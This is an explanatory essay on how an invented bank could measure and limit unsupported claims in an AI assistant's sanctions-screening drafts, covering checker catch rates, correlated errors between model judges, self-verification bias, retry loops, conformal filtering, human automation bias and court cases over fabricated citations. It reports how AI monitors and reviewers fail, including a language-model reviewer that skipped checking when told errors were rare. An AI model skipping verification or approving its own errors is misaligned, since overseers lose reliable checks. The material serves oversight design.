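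Two analysts read each pair of records before the model compares them, because an analyst who had already seen the model answer "Confirmed match" might repeat it. They record whether the evidence establishes that the records describe one person, establishes that they describe two, or is not enough to tell. The bank needs this label to count unsupported claims. A second label gives the true answer, where the bank knows it from later investigation, and the bank needs it to count false and missed matches.

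The analysts can't anticipate every claim a draft will make, such as that a policy clause allows a freeze. Someone has to judge the claims they didn't anticipate after the model has written them, preferably without knowing whether the draft passed the checks.

Using another model to write the labels would be cheaper but could hide errors. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) graded models against other models' answers. Each grader overstated the accuracy of models weaker than itself, because it marked a wrong answer as right whenever it had made the same mistake.

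The table gives invented results for the drafts before any check runs. A comparison can fit several groups, so the bank counts it in the lowest row that applies.

| Group | Comparisons a year | Test cases | Test drafts with an unsupported claim | Estimate for the year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near-matches with complete fields | 12,000 | 300 | 6 | 240 |
| Missing fields | 6,000 | 300 | 24 | 480 |
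| Requests that presuppose a match | 1,800 | 300 | 45 | 270 |
| True matches | 200 | 100 | 5 | 10 |
| Total | 20,000 | 1,000 | 80 | 1,000 |

In the test, 8% of the drafts contain an unsupported claim. The estimate for the year is lower, at 5%, because the test has a much larger share of hard cases than the bank's normal work. To get the yearly figure, the bank weights each group's error rate by the number of comparisons in that group.

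The bank should set the test's rules, including when to stop, before running it, as Hobbs and Hinson did. GauntletScore's running score was 79.03% at the first checkpoint, 79.89% by the third and 79.51% at the end, so a team that could stop at any time might have reported a slightly better result.

The measurement also needs a rule for checks that produce no usable result. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) audited an experiment in which models reviewed documents and code. Fourteen sessions had crashed, timed out or returned unreadable output, and the original scoring had counted them as reviews that found nothing wrong. Under that scoring, if the bank's checker timed out, it would be counted as having approved the draft.

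### From a catch rate to a leak rate

Suppose the bank sends its 20,000 drafts to a support checker that catches 67% of unsupported claims and accepts 89% of supported ones, roughly the rates of two of GauntletScore's readers. For simplicity, treat each draft as one claim. The invented year then looks like this:

| Drafts | Passed | Flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsupported | 330 | 670 | 1,000 |
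| Sound | 16,910 | 2,090 | 19,000 |
| Total | 17,240 | 2,760 | 20,000 |

If q is the share of drafts that are unsupported and c is the share of those that the checks catch, the leak rate is

q × (1 − c) = 0.05 × 0.33 = 1.65%

Reviewers receive 2,090 false alarms and 670 correct ones, so about three in four flagged drafts are sound. A prompt that halved the number of unsupported drafts would also halve the number that get past the checker, to 165, but false alarms would barely change, at 2,145. Chenene and colleagues' checker caught 75% of bad arguments and kept 45% of good ones. At those rates, 250 unsupported drafts a year would get past the bank's checker, but there would be 10,450 false alarms.

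The bank can't rely on the 67% without measuring it on its own drafts. In Hobbs and Hinson's results, Reader B caught only 33% of the unsupported claims in summaries of long news articles but 89% on FactCheck-GPT, another part of the benchmark. At the bank, those rates would mean 667 leaks or 108. (The news set had only 57 unsupported claims, so the lower rate is itself uncertain.)

The bank's own test would also give an imprecise estimate. If the checker caught 54 of the 80 unsupported test drafts, its measured catch rate would be 67.5%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 57% to 77%. At those rates, roughly 230 to 430 unsupported drafts would get through each year. To narrow the range, the bank needs to test more unsupported drafts rather than more cases that the model handles well.

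### Unsupported drafts and false matches

The 330 leaked drafts may include some correct matches, because a draft is unsupported if the model lacked enough evidence for the match, even when the listed person really is the right one.

Suppose 130 of the invented bank's leaked drafts assert a match and 200 deny one, all on pairs like Ana Costa's, where 2 customers in 100 are the listed person. About 127 of the asserted matches would be false, and about 4 of the denials would be missed matches. An audit of outcomes alone would find these 131 errors but miss the other 199 drafts, which are true by luck.

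The leak rate also leaves out false matches that the evidence supports, such as one caused by a clerk's error in the list entry. The bank therefore needs both counts, but it shouldn't add them, because the 127 drafts would be counted twice.

### When two checks miss the same drafts

Multiplying the miss rates of two checks underestimates how many false confirmations get through if the checks tend to miss the same drafts. If each check misses a third of the invented bank's 1,000 unsupported drafts, multiplying the rates gives a ninth, or 111 drafts missed by both. But suppose the model has expanded the initial "A." to "Ana" in 333 of those drafts, and both checks accept that as a match between the two names. Both then miss the same 333 drafts, so the second check catches none of the drafts the first one missed.

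Most pairs of checks fall somewhere in between. The share that both miss is

m₁m₂ + ρ × √(m₁(1 − m₁) × m₂(1 − m₂))

where m₁ and m₂ are the shares of unsupported drafts that each check misses, and ρ is the correlation between their misses. With both shares at a third, this comes to 1/9 + 2ρ/9.

| Correlation between misses | Unsupported drafts that pass both checks, out of 1,000 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 111 |
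| 0.2 | 156 |
| 0.4 | 200 |
| 0.6 | 244 |
| 1 | 333 |

Recent measurements show that different language models often make the same errors. Kim and colleagues compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random. On a second leaderboard, with 349 models and usually more options per question, they chose the same wrong option 42% of the time, compared with 13% at random. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when different companies had made them.

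*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports an even higher rate. When models failed a question, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one of the models was right on 98.4%. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), models from three developers forecast the answers to 568 questions, and their errors had an average correlation of 0.77.

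Current models show the same pattern when they act as judges. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on choosing the better of two responses. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, and all three made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. If the misses of the bank's two checks were equally correlated, about 236 drafts would pass both. This estimate is only a rough guide, because choosing the better response is a different task from checking whether a claim is supported.

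*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* tested whether models fail together because some questions are hard for everyone. It grouped its questions by how much 100 human annotators had disagreed on them. On the main dataset, difficulty measured this way explained only 7% to 14% of the gap between the nine-model panel's accuracy and that of independent judges. When all nine models agreed, they were right only 90.9% of the time.

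#### Choosing a second check that differs

Review by a different model can still help. Song planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code, tutorials and scripts that a language model had written. Two reviews by the same model, each in a new session, found 42.7% of the errors. Replacing one of them with a review by GPT-5.4 raised this to 56.7%. But the mixed pair didn't find significantly more errors than two GPT-5.4 reviews did, so the gain may have come from GPT-5.4's ability rather than from using two different models. A smaller model from another company did no better than the original model. The evidence is fairly weak because Song could not verify the records of the same-model reviews.

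In "Agreement Overstates Evidence", leading models shared far fewer errors with small, openly available models (a correlation of 0.07) than with each other. Adding five small models to six leading ones raised the panel's effective number of independent judges from 1.88 to 3.83. But the larger panel's majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three leading models from different companies.

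*Blind to the Pivotal Vote* (2026) replaced one of seven model judges with a separate verification signal. The panel became more accurate, but only on questions where the vote had been close, and the estimated number of independent votes did not clearly change. A bank that judged new checks only by that estimate might discard a useful one.

The average correlation between judges' votes can also fall while the panel becomes less accurate. "Agreement Overstates Evidence" simulated this by reversing the correct answers on questions where one group of judges shared a bias. The correlation fell from 0.22 to 0.07, but the majority was wrong more often. It's safer for the bank to run both checks on its drafts labelled as unsupported and count how many pass both than to rely on the correlation.

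### Models that judge their own answers

The simplest second check is to have the model that wrote the draft review it. *Verification Mirage* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested this with six small models that answer questions about medical images. Each model judged its own answers in a fresh session, with no indication that the answers were its own. On average, the models accepted 71% of their wrong answers.

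Jin and colleagues then had every model judge wrong answers from all six. After they adjusted for how lenient each judge was and how convincing each model's errors were, the odds of a model accepting its own wrong answers were still 2.3 to 8.5 times as high as the odds of it accepting another model's. If a model would accept another model's wrong answer 50% of the time, it would accept a similar one of its own about 70% to 90% of the time.

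When a model answered the question again without seeing its earlier attempt, it still gave the same or a compatible wrong answer in 79% of cases. Asking a narrower question worked better. Jin and colleagues had the model identify a visible detail that would distinguish its answer from an alternative, then had a fresh session look for that detail without seeing either answer. This caught 24% of the wrongly accepted answers but also overturned 12% of the correctly accepted ones.

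The models had only about 4 to 8 billion parameters, and judging scans is harder than reading two short records, so the bank shouldn't expect the same rates. But the result is another reason to extract the list entry's details in a separate prompt, which the bank can also use to check the finished draft.

### Regenerating until a draft passes

Some systems respond to a failed check by generating a new draft and checking again. Suppose half of the invented assistant's drafts on a hard case are unsupported, and the checker passes 33% of those and 89% of the sound ones. One attempt has three possible results:

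- It releases an unsupported draft with a probability of 0.5 × 0.33, or 16.5%.
- It releases a sound draft with a probability of 0.5 × 0.89, or 44.5%.
- It releases nothing with a probability of 39%.

If the system tries again after every failure, and each attempt has the same chances, the probability that it has released an unsupported draft after n attempts is

0.165 × (1 − 0.39ⁿ)/(1 − 0.39)

| Attempts allowed | Unsupported draft released | Sound draft released | Nothing released |
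|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16.5% | 44.5% | 39.0% |
| 2 | 22.9% | 61.9% | 15.2% |
| 3 | 25.4% | 68.6% | 5.9% |
| Unlimited | 27.0% | 73.0% | 0% |

At each attempt, 27% of the drafts that pass are unsupported, so retries don't make the released drafts worse on average. Retries do harm because the system keeps trying until it releases a draft in cases that would otherwise have gone to a person after one failure.

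Retries are much more dangerous on harder cases. If 95% of the drafts on a case are unsupported, one attempt releases an unsupported draft 31% of the time. Allowing unlimited attempts raises this to 88%, because each new unsupported draft could get past the checker.

The calculation assumes that the checker's errors vary from one attempt to the next. If the checker always caught or always missed a particular false claim, retries would not change the result. Returning the checker's comments to the model also changes the chance that a false claim is accepted. Jin and colleagues ran such a loop for five rounds. Depending on the dataset, 67% to 96% of the initially wrong answers were still wrong but accepted at the end, and only 1.5% to 5.9% were corrected. The bank should therefore count accepted false claims per case rather than per attempt, and its test should allow as many retries as the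 live system does.

### The probability needed to assert a match

How sure the system should be before it asserts a match depends on what each error costs. Let p be the probability that the assertion is right. Asserting the match has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C(false), where C(false) is the cost of a false match. Saying nothing has an expected cost of p × C(missed), where C(missed) is the cost of a missed match. Asserting is cheaper when

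(1 − p) × C(false) < p × C(missed)

which rearranges to

p > C(false)/(C(false) + C(missed))

If a false match does nine times as much harm as a missed one, the system should assert a match only when its confidence is above 90%. This is Kalai and colleagues' confidence target, with harm in place of points.

In sanctions screening, a missed match may cost far more than a false one. Suppose the invented bank puts the cost of a false match at €3,000 and that of a missed match at €300,000. The threshold is then 3,000/303,000, or about 1%. Ana Costa's chance of being the listed person is about 2%, which is above the threshold, so under this rule the bank would assert a match that is almost certainly false.

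This happens because the rule allows only two choices and treats silence as "no match". The bank can also leave the case open and pay an analyst to review it. If the review costs €30 and is always right, asserting a match is cheaper only when (1 − p) × 3,000 is below 30, so p must be above 99%. Denying a match is cheaper than a review only when p × 300,000 is below 30, so p must be below 0.01%. Cases in between, including Ana Costa's, should go to the analyst.

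The bank should estimate p from the share of similar test cases that turned out to be matches. Even when p is high, the draft can't include the word "confirmed" unless the records establish the match.

### Conformal methods

A threshold for single claims doesn't show how often a whole draft will contain an error. Conformal prediction, a statistical technique, uses labelled examples to control such error rates. *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees* (Mohri and Hashimoto, 2024) adapts it to the factual claims in a model's free text.

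They split each example output into claims, give each claim a confidence score, and label it correct or incorrect. For each output, they find the lowest cut-off that would leave only correct claims at that cut-off and any higher one. They then sort the n cut-offs from lowest to highest and choose the one in position

k = ⌈(n + 1) × (1 − α)⌉

where α is the error rate the user will accept and the brackets mean rounding up. In each new output, the program deletes the claims that don't clear the chosen cut-off.

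Suppose the invented bank labels 99 drafts and accepts an error rate of 10%. Then k is 100 × 0.9, or 90. Suppose also that the 90th cut-off is 0.87. In the draft about Ana Costa, the bank keeps "The surname and birth year agree", which scores 0.98, and removes "She is the listed person", which scores 0.60.

The method works because the new draft has a lowest safe cut-off of its own. If the draft comes from the same source as the 99 examples, that cut-off is equally likely to take any of the 100 positions among them. It has a 90% chance of being one of the lowest 90, in which case 0.87 is high enough to remove every wrong claim. In general,

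P(every remaining claim is correct) ≥ 1 − α

With n labelled drafts, the guaranteed error rate can't be lower than 1/(n + 1), so a 1% target needs at least 99 labelled drafts and a 0.1% target needs at least 999. A 1% guarantee would still allow an average of 200 faulty drafts among the bank's 20,000 a year.

Mohri and Hashimoto tested the method on GPT-4. It raised the share of outputs without errors from 30% to 80% for short biographies and from 75% to 95% for maths problems, while keeping most of the claims. The guarantee depends on how the bank's analysts label claims. If they label a claim correct only when the two records establish it, the guarantee covers whether the records support the claims. If they label it by who the person turned out to be, the guarantee covers only whether the claims are true, so lucky guesses count as correct.

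#### When the guarantee fails

The proof assumes exchangeability, which means that the labelled drafts and the new one were equally likely to come in any order. A new model, prompt or sanctions list can break this assumption. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, set the cut-off using claims written by GPT-4 and applied it to output from other models. The share of error-free outputs sometimes fell below the target, especially for maths problems and high targets.

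They also replaced some true claims in the test outputs with plausible false ones, and the share of error-free outputs dropped sharply. Adding enough false claims to the calibration examples brought the share back to the target, but the method then deleted everything in many more outputs. An empty output counts as error-free, so the bank should also report how many drafts still have content. As scorers, small trained checkers matched or beat much larger general models while using less than a hundredth of the computation.

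Even when the assumption holds, the guarantee is an average over all cases. *Large language model validity via enhanced conformal prediction methods* (2024) found that filtered answers were much less likely to be correct when their subjects were probably rare in the training data. At the invented bank, 90% of all drafts could be free of errors, but only 52% of drafts for the 5% of customers whose names the model handles badly, compared with 92% for the rest.

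Researchers have since tried to fix several of these weaknesses. Deleting a claim can leave its conclusion without a basis. If the program removes "the list entry gives the first name as Ana", it should also remove "so all three names agree". *Though Language Models Err While They Strive* (2026) describes a method that maps which claims depend on others and keeps the reasoning intact, but someone has to know those links in advance. *Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling* (2026) samples outputs that meet the calibrated standard instead of deleting claims afterwards. Its outputs stayed close to the target and were more useful than filtered ones, particularly when claims depended heavily on each other.

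*Conditional Factuality Controlled LLMs with Generalization Certificates via Conformal Sampling* (2026) lets the cut-off vary with the prompt, but offers a weaker guarantee, that the set of answers it returns probably includes at least one correct answer. For Ana Costa, a set containing both "match" and "no match" would always meet that standard, but the analyst still wouldn't know which was correct.

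### What a test without failures proves

Suppose the invented bank improves its system and tests it on 300 comparisons drawn at random from a normal year. No unsupported claim gets through. The leak rate could still be well above zero, because a system with a leak rate of r has a probability of (1 − r)³⁰⁰ of passing such a test. Setting this to 5% gives

r = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.99%

A system that let false confirmations through about 1% of the time, or in 200 drafts a year at this bank, would therefore still pass the test about one time in 20. The bank can rule out only rates above about 1% with 95% confidence. This limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of test cases.

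| Cases without a failure | Highest leak rate not ruled out | Leaks a year at the invented bank |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.0% | 590 |
| 300 | 1.0% | 199 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 60 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 20 |

To show that the system lets through no more than one wrong draft a year, the bank would need about 60,000 cases without a failure, which is three years of comparisons. A single failure in the 300 cases would raise the upper limit on the failure rate to about 1.6%, or more than 300 wrong drafts a year.

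Running 100 pairs three times each provides less evidence than running 300 different pairs, because a system that handles a pair correctly once will probably do so again. "Agreement Overstates Evidence" found a similar problem when ten judges compared two sets of responses on samples of 100 questions. Treating all 1,000 votes in a sample as independent gave a statistically significant difference in 79% of the samples, while treating each question as one observation did so in only 52%.

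The limit also applies only to the kind of case tested. If all 300 clean cases were near-matches with complete fields, the bank could rule out more than about 120 leaks a year among its 12,000 comparisons of that kind. It would have learned nothing about the 1,800 requests that presuppose a match, which had the highest error rate in its first test. If the bank then replaced the model, it would have to restart its count of clean cases from zero.

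## What to do with a flagged claim, and who answers for a released one

A bank that has measured its error rates still has to decide what to do with each draft. In the invented year, the support checker flags 2,760 of the 20,000 drafts. About three in four of those are sound, so whatever the bank does with flagged drafts will mostly affect sound ones.

### Four responses to a failed check

| Response | Harm it prevents | Harm it can cause |
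|---|---|---|
| Block the draft | Nobody reads or acts on the unsupported claim | The reader loses the sound parts too, and a payment that depends on the note may stop |
| Remove the claim | The sound parts reach the reader without it | The shortened draft looks complete, although it may now omit a conflict |
| Replace it with an abstention | The reader learns that the question is open | A hurried reader may treat "not settled" as "no match" |
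| Send the case to a person | Someone can obtain evidence that the model lacked | The case waits, and the reviewer may approve the error |

Blocking makes most sense when a program would act on the draft without anyone reading it. But if Ana Costa's rent payment can't go out until the bank has a screening note, blocking the note also delays the payment.

Removing a claim is most dangerous when the checker is wrong. Suppose a draft reads "The surname and birth year agree. The passport numbers differ." If the checker wrongly flags the passport sentence and the program deletes it, the analyst sees only that the surname and birth year agree. The program should replace the deleted sentence with a visible note, such as "Passport comparison removed after a failed check".

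An abstention keeps the question open if the checker names the detail that would settle it. Experts would soon disregard a vague "unable to determine" if it appeared on thousands of sound drafts. Hobbs and Hinson warn that flagging true statements wastes experts' time and teaches them to ignore the checker.

Sending every flag to a person creates a queue. At the invented bank, 2,760 flags a year come to about 11 per working day. Suppose its analysts can review 15 a day, and a long update to the sanctions list produces 60 flags at once. They clear 15 that day, but new flags keep arriving, so the backlog of 45 falls by only four a day and lasts more than two weeks. The bank should first review the flags where waiting would do the most harm, so that a payment for an operation doesn't wait behind a dormant savings account.

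Some cases can't wait. The hospital patient may have a penicillin allergy on a second record, and a records clerk might need an hour to compare the files. Blocking the summary would leave the doctor with nothing in the meantime. If the software shows the possible match immediately, the doctor can choose a different antibiotic while the clerk works.

The bank also needs a rule that if the reviewer hasn't answered by the deadline, the status stays "possible" and the case goes to someone else. If the software defaults to "match" or "no match" instead, it records a result that nobody has checked.

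### After a passed check

Under 2% of the invented bank's passed drafts are unsupported, but the share is far higher among passed drafts that assert a match. About 127 of the unsupported drafts that pass assert a false match. The bank has only 200 true matches a year, and the checker would pass at most 169 supported drafts about them, so more than 40% of the passed drafts that assert a match would be false.

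Passing the check can be enough to justify showing a draft to an analyst or holding a payment for a day, because those steps are reversible. Closing an account, naming a customer to the police or giving a blood transfusion needs further evidence.

A second source helps only if it could have disagreed with the first. In *Mata v. Avianca*, a 2023 case in New York, lawyers cited court decisions that ChatGPT had invented. When the other side and the court challenged the citations, the lawyers submitted copies of the decisions, which ChatGPT had also generated (Charlotin, *AI Hallucination Cases*). Even a specialised tool may not be an adequate second source. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 study that found hallucination rates of 17% to 33% in legal research systems that retrieve documents before answering.

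In Ana Costa's case, a commercial database that copies the government's list would repeat any mistake in it, but a full date of birth from the authority that listed A. Costa would be new evidence.

A waiting period gives contrary evidence time to arrive, but someone has to look for it. Anthropic did not discover the Philadelphia tip for 72 days. Suppose the bank is about to close 100 accounts because of false matches. If it tells the customers and waits ten days, and 70 of them send a document that disproves the match, 30 wrongful closures remain. If it waits without telling anyone, it may still close all 100.

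Sanctions law generally requires banks to freeze a listed person's assets without delay, so a bank can't wait before acting. It can put a temporary hold on the money while it investigates, and apply the waiting period only to steps that are harder to reverse.

### How well people catch errors

Sending a draft to a person for review relies on people noticing errors in AI output. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes automation bias, a persistent tendency to rely too much on automated output and discount information that contradicts it. The strength of this bias varies with the task, the interface and how accountable people are for the result.

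The interface can make a large difference. In *To Believe or Not To Believe*, Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) asked 162 people recruited online to check details that an AI system had supposedly extracted from three news articles about threatened animals. Each person judged 15 answers, of which 30% were wrong on average. One group had the full article, another had the three paragraphs that best matched each answer's wording, and the third had a language model's explanation of the answer.

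| Supporting information | Seconds per answer | Answers accepted | Wrong answers caught | Right answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 45.8 | 71.5% | 74% | 91% |
| Three paragraphs | 33.0 | 64.7% | 81% | 84% |
| Model's explanation | 25.4 | 86.5% | 41% | 98% |

(The last two columns are estimates calculated from the acceptance and accuracy rates that Irons and colleagues report.)

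People who read explanations were the fastest and missed more than half of the errors, yet they were as confident as everyone else. The problem was hard to see in overall accuracy, which was 80.8% with explanations and 85.7% with the full article, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. Readers of the explanations accepted nearly every right answer, which made up for most of the wrong answers they accepted.

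The explanations in this test were unusually one-sided. Irons and colleagues told participants that a different AI would check each answer, but they instructed that AI to justify the answer. A model asked to argue both sides might mislead people less. The participants also had no professional stake in the answers. The type of support made no significant difference to accuracy on short, simple answers such as place names, but accuracy suffered on lists and summaries, which are more like a sanctions note.

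Zhu and colleagues tested people on mathematics instead. They recruited 19 undergraduates who had passed a screening test and used 40 model answers to competition problems, half of them wrong. Each student judged eight answers with the model's explanation and eight without, and couldn't use a calculator or scratch paper. The students made 127 correct judgments out of 152 (83.6%) without explanations and 123 out of 152 (80.9%) with them. The difference could easily be chance, but the explanations didn't help as much as one might expect worked solutions to.

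Changing the style of the explanations didn't reliably help either. Zhu and colleagues tried numbered steps, more formal wording and simpler wording, and got mixed results with language models as raters. They also rewrote the explanations to sound uncertain when the model had low confidence. This worked no better than making every explanation sound uncertain, because the model's confidence was a poor guide to which answers were wrong.

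Seeing only the model's answers can also mislead people. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), participants answered 122 questions on which a model had low confidence. The model was right on 46 of them. Seeing its top two answers made people much more accurate on those 46 but gave no significant benefit on the other 76. This imbalance didn't appear when people worked on smaller parts of a question without seeing the model's answers.

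A reviewer's effort may depend on how many errors they expect. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) gave a reviewer briefs of which 30% contained errors. When told the true rate, the reviewer looked something up in all 40 reviews. When told the rate was 3%, it looked nothing up in 29 of 40, and wrong figures reached the client in 22.5% of the briefs. The reviewer was a language model whose prompt stated the downsides of checking, so this isn't direct evidence about people, but it is a reason not to tell analysts that an assistant is "95% accurate". In the invented bank's test, 2% of drafts on complete near-matches were unsupported, compared with 15% of drafts on requests that presupposed a match, so analysts should know the rate for the kind of case they are reviewing.

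The bank can measure how well its reviewers catch errors by adding drafts that contain known errors to their normal queue. *Counting the Bandages* warns that planted errors can make detection look better than it is, so the bank should reuse real errors from past drafts where it can.

### What the reviewer should see

The experiments suggest giving the reviewer the source fields before the model's conclusion. Suppose the invented list entry comes with a notice that describes A. Costa as a man. The draft "The surname and birth year agree" would be accurate and would pass a field comparison and a support checker, but it would leave out the most useful fact in the file. The review screen could look like this:

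| Field | Customer record | List entry | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sex | Female | Male | Conflict |
| First name | Ana | A. | Missing |
| Passport number | On file | Blank | Missing |
| Surname | Costa | Costa | Agree |
| Birth year | 1984 | 1984 | Agree |

The conflict comes first, where a hurried analyst will see it. Code should fill in the table, just as it fills in the bank's notes. The screen should also show how common the surname is and how many other candidates the search returned.

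The analyst then chooses "same person", "different people" or "not settled" and names the field that decided it. The software shows the model's draft only after that. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarises earlier research in which asking people to decide before they saw an AI recommendation reduced over-reliance. In Zhu and colleagues' less favourable account of this research, such methods reduce over-reliance without making people better at knowing when to rely on the AI, so some of the gain may come from rejecting good advice as well. Similarly, in Irons and colleagues' test, the people who saw paragraphs caught the most errors but rejected more right answers than the other groups did.

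*An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) tested several prompts designed to make people think before accepting AI plans and drafts. Participants were still generally less accurate on tasks with planted errors than on tasks without them, which is another reason for caution.

If the analyst and the draft disagree, a second analyst should decide without seeing either answer, so that the bank gets an independent judgment rather than an endorsement of an earlier one.

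### Evidence from the courts

Lawyers have a strong incentive to check their filings because they sign them and face penalties for false ones, but many have still filed text that a model made up. Damien Charlotin's database listed 1,455 cases on 17 May 2026. Vaquill AI, a company that sells legal software, found 2,184 on 10 October, 1,492 of them in the United States. The list grew by about five cases a day between those dates. Hobbs and Hinson give 2,292 for November, from more than 40 countries.

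Charlotin's database includes decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on hallucinated material, usually invented citations, and a few in which AI use was alleged but not confirmed. Some of the people involved had no lawyer. The database can't be used to calculate how often review fails, because nobody knows how many AI-assisted filings were correct or how many errors went unnoticed.

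In one of the worst cases, Stephen Aarons, a lawyer in New Mexico, was appealing Oscar Renee Sandoval's murder conviction and life sentence. According to *Lawyer cites fake witnesses in murder case and blames ChatGPT*, a Reuters report published by KSL, he gave ChatGPT a computer-generated transcript and other case materials and expected "a bulletproof summary". His brief contained testimony from four witnesses who didn't exist, including two supposed police officers. It also attributed false testimony to real people, according to Bot Mutiny's *NM Supreme Court Holds Lawyer in Contempt Over ChatGPT Brief* (2026), citing the court's order. In some of that invented testimony, one of them accused Sandoval, Aarons's own client, of threatening him.

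Aarons admitted he hadn't verified the brief before signing it. In September 2026, the state's Supreme Court held him in contempt, fined him $5,000 and referred him to a disciplinary board. A public defender took over the appeal. Searching the transcript for each witness's name would probably have exposed the four fabrications in minutes.

In a Georgia murder case, prosecutor Deborah Leslie prepared a proposed order with citations that AI had fabricated. The trial judge adopted much of it, including false citations, when refusing Hannah Payne a new trial, according to Virginia Lawyers Weekly (2026). Bloomberg Government's *Georgia Prosecutor Punished for AI Errors in Murder Case Briefs* (2026) reports that the Georgia Supreme Court vacated the order in May 2026 and suspended Leslie from practising before it for six months. The judge's review should have been an independent check, but the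 judge started from a finished text that a prosecutor had already endorsed.

When reviewers on the same side miss an error, the other side may find it. In the *Concord* case, Anthropic's lawyers missed Claude's wrong title and authors in a manual check, and the music publishers' lawyers then revealed the error, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic is forced to apologize after Claude undercuts its legal team*. Colorado Politics' *10th Circuit warns lawyers after finding fake case in filing* (2026) reports that in *Picon-Diaz v. Bondi*, an immigration case, the government pointed out that a decision cited against it did not exist. An opponent has a reason to look up every citation. Ana Costa would have an equally strong reason to challenge a false match, but she can't do so unless the bank tells her about it.

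#### Rules that require verification

In September 2026, the federal appeals court for the Tenth Circuit, which decided *Picon-Diaz*, proposed a rule on filings prepared with generative AI. According to Hobbs and Hinson, the rule would require a human to review any such filing and verify its cited authorities, quotations and citations. The Tenth Circuit Bankruptcy Appellate Panel, a separate body, had already issued an order on AI in submissions, *General Order No. 11* (2025).

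The federal appeals court for the Fifth Circuit considered a rule on AI and rejected it, according to the law firm Snell & Wilmer. But the Eastern District of Texas already required people without lawyers to verify computer-generated content before it revised its rule in October 2025.

Courts can already punish false filings without a special rule, as New Mexico's did, so a new rule may add little deterrence. Its advantage is that it specifies what the reviewer must compare. "Check every quotation against the decision it comes from" is harder to satisfy with a quick read than "review the draft". But reviewers following a rule limited to authorities and quotations might not have caught the invented witnesses, unless courts also applied the rule to references to the trial record.

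### Who is answerable

An organisation that uses a model to speak to customers should expect to be held responsible for what the model tells them. The tribunal in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* rejected the argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own statements. The decision doesn't bind courts in other countries, where the outcome depends on local law and what the customer lost.

An American case resembles Ana Costa's more closely, although it involved no language model. In 2011, a car dealer refused to sell to Sergio Ramirez after a TransUnion credit report flagged him as a potential match with the US sanctions list. TransUnion's software had compared only first and last names. In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), the US Supreme Court allowed 1,853 people whose flagged reports had gone to businesses to seek damages for the inaccurate alerts. Another 6,332 people had similar alerts in files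 that TransUnion hadn't sent out, and the court ruled that they couldn't sue over those alerts in federal court because they had suffered no concrete harm.

The person who signs a draft remains responsible for it, even if they bought it from someone else. In a case described by The Volokh Conspiracy (2025), a judge fined a lawyer $1,500 over a brief that a contract lawyer had written, and ordered him to report both himself and the contract lawyer to their state bars. A bank may have a contractual claim against the company that supplied its model, but that claim is separate from what the bank owes Ana Costa.

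#### Duties in the European Union

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) generally gives people the right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing if those decisions have legal or similarly significant effects. Freezing an account could well have such an effect, and the rule may still apply if an analyst signs off on every freeze without exception. In a 2023 case about the credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on the score.

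The EU AI Act goes further for systems it classes as high-risk. Providers must design each system so that people can understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias and override its output. Organisations that use these systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. These duties are law, but they don't apply yet. Most were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus, entered into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act, such as remote biometric identification, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

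The Act will require two competent people to separately verify any remote biometric identification, such as a match between a face in a video and a police database, before anyone acts on it. National or EU law can exempt the police from this requirement as disproportionate, so it might not protect someone in Robert Williams's position. The list of high-risk uses doesn't name sanctions screening by banks, so the invented bank's assistant may fall outside these duties. It would still be sensible for the bank to require two separate verifications before it closes an account.

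#### FINRA's guidance

FINRA says in its 2026 oversight report that its existing rules, including those on supervision, apply to generative AI as they do to other technology. It suggests that firms meet these existing duties by logging prompts and outputs, tracking which model version they used and when, and having people review the output. The report creates no new legal requirements. Its suggestions are aimed at broker-dealers, and the invented bank would come under FINRA only through a brokerage business.

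### Logging, notice and correction

The bank can answer for a claim only if it can reconstruct how the claim was made. For each comparison, it should log the two records as they stood that day, the prompt and model version, the draft, the result of every check, what the reviewer saw and decided, and who received the result. Without the original records, an investigator can't tell whether the model overstated the evidence or the evidence was wrong.

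The AI Act will require organisations to keep the logs of high-risk systems for at least six months. Six months would be too short for the hypothetical bank. It should keep the evidence for as long as the match can affect the customer, and give access only to people who need it.

A notice lets the customer supply the missing detail. Ana Costa's could read:

> We have paused one payment because your surname and birth year match those in an entry on a sanctions list. The entry gives only an initial, so we do not know whether it refers to you. Please send us a copy of your passport. An analyst will reply within two working days.

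The notice should go out when the bank places the hold, so she can make other arrangements for her rent. It should also be complete. TransUnion sent Ramirez a copy of his credit file that left out the sanctions alert, then mentioned the alert in a separate letter. In New Mexico, Aarons didn't tell his client that the brief contained false statements.

Banks can't always explain themselves fully, because laws against money laundering commonly forbid a bank to tell customers that it has reported a suspicion about them. The bank can usually still ask for an identity document, but its lawyers should approve the wording in advance so that an analyst doesn't have to improvise.

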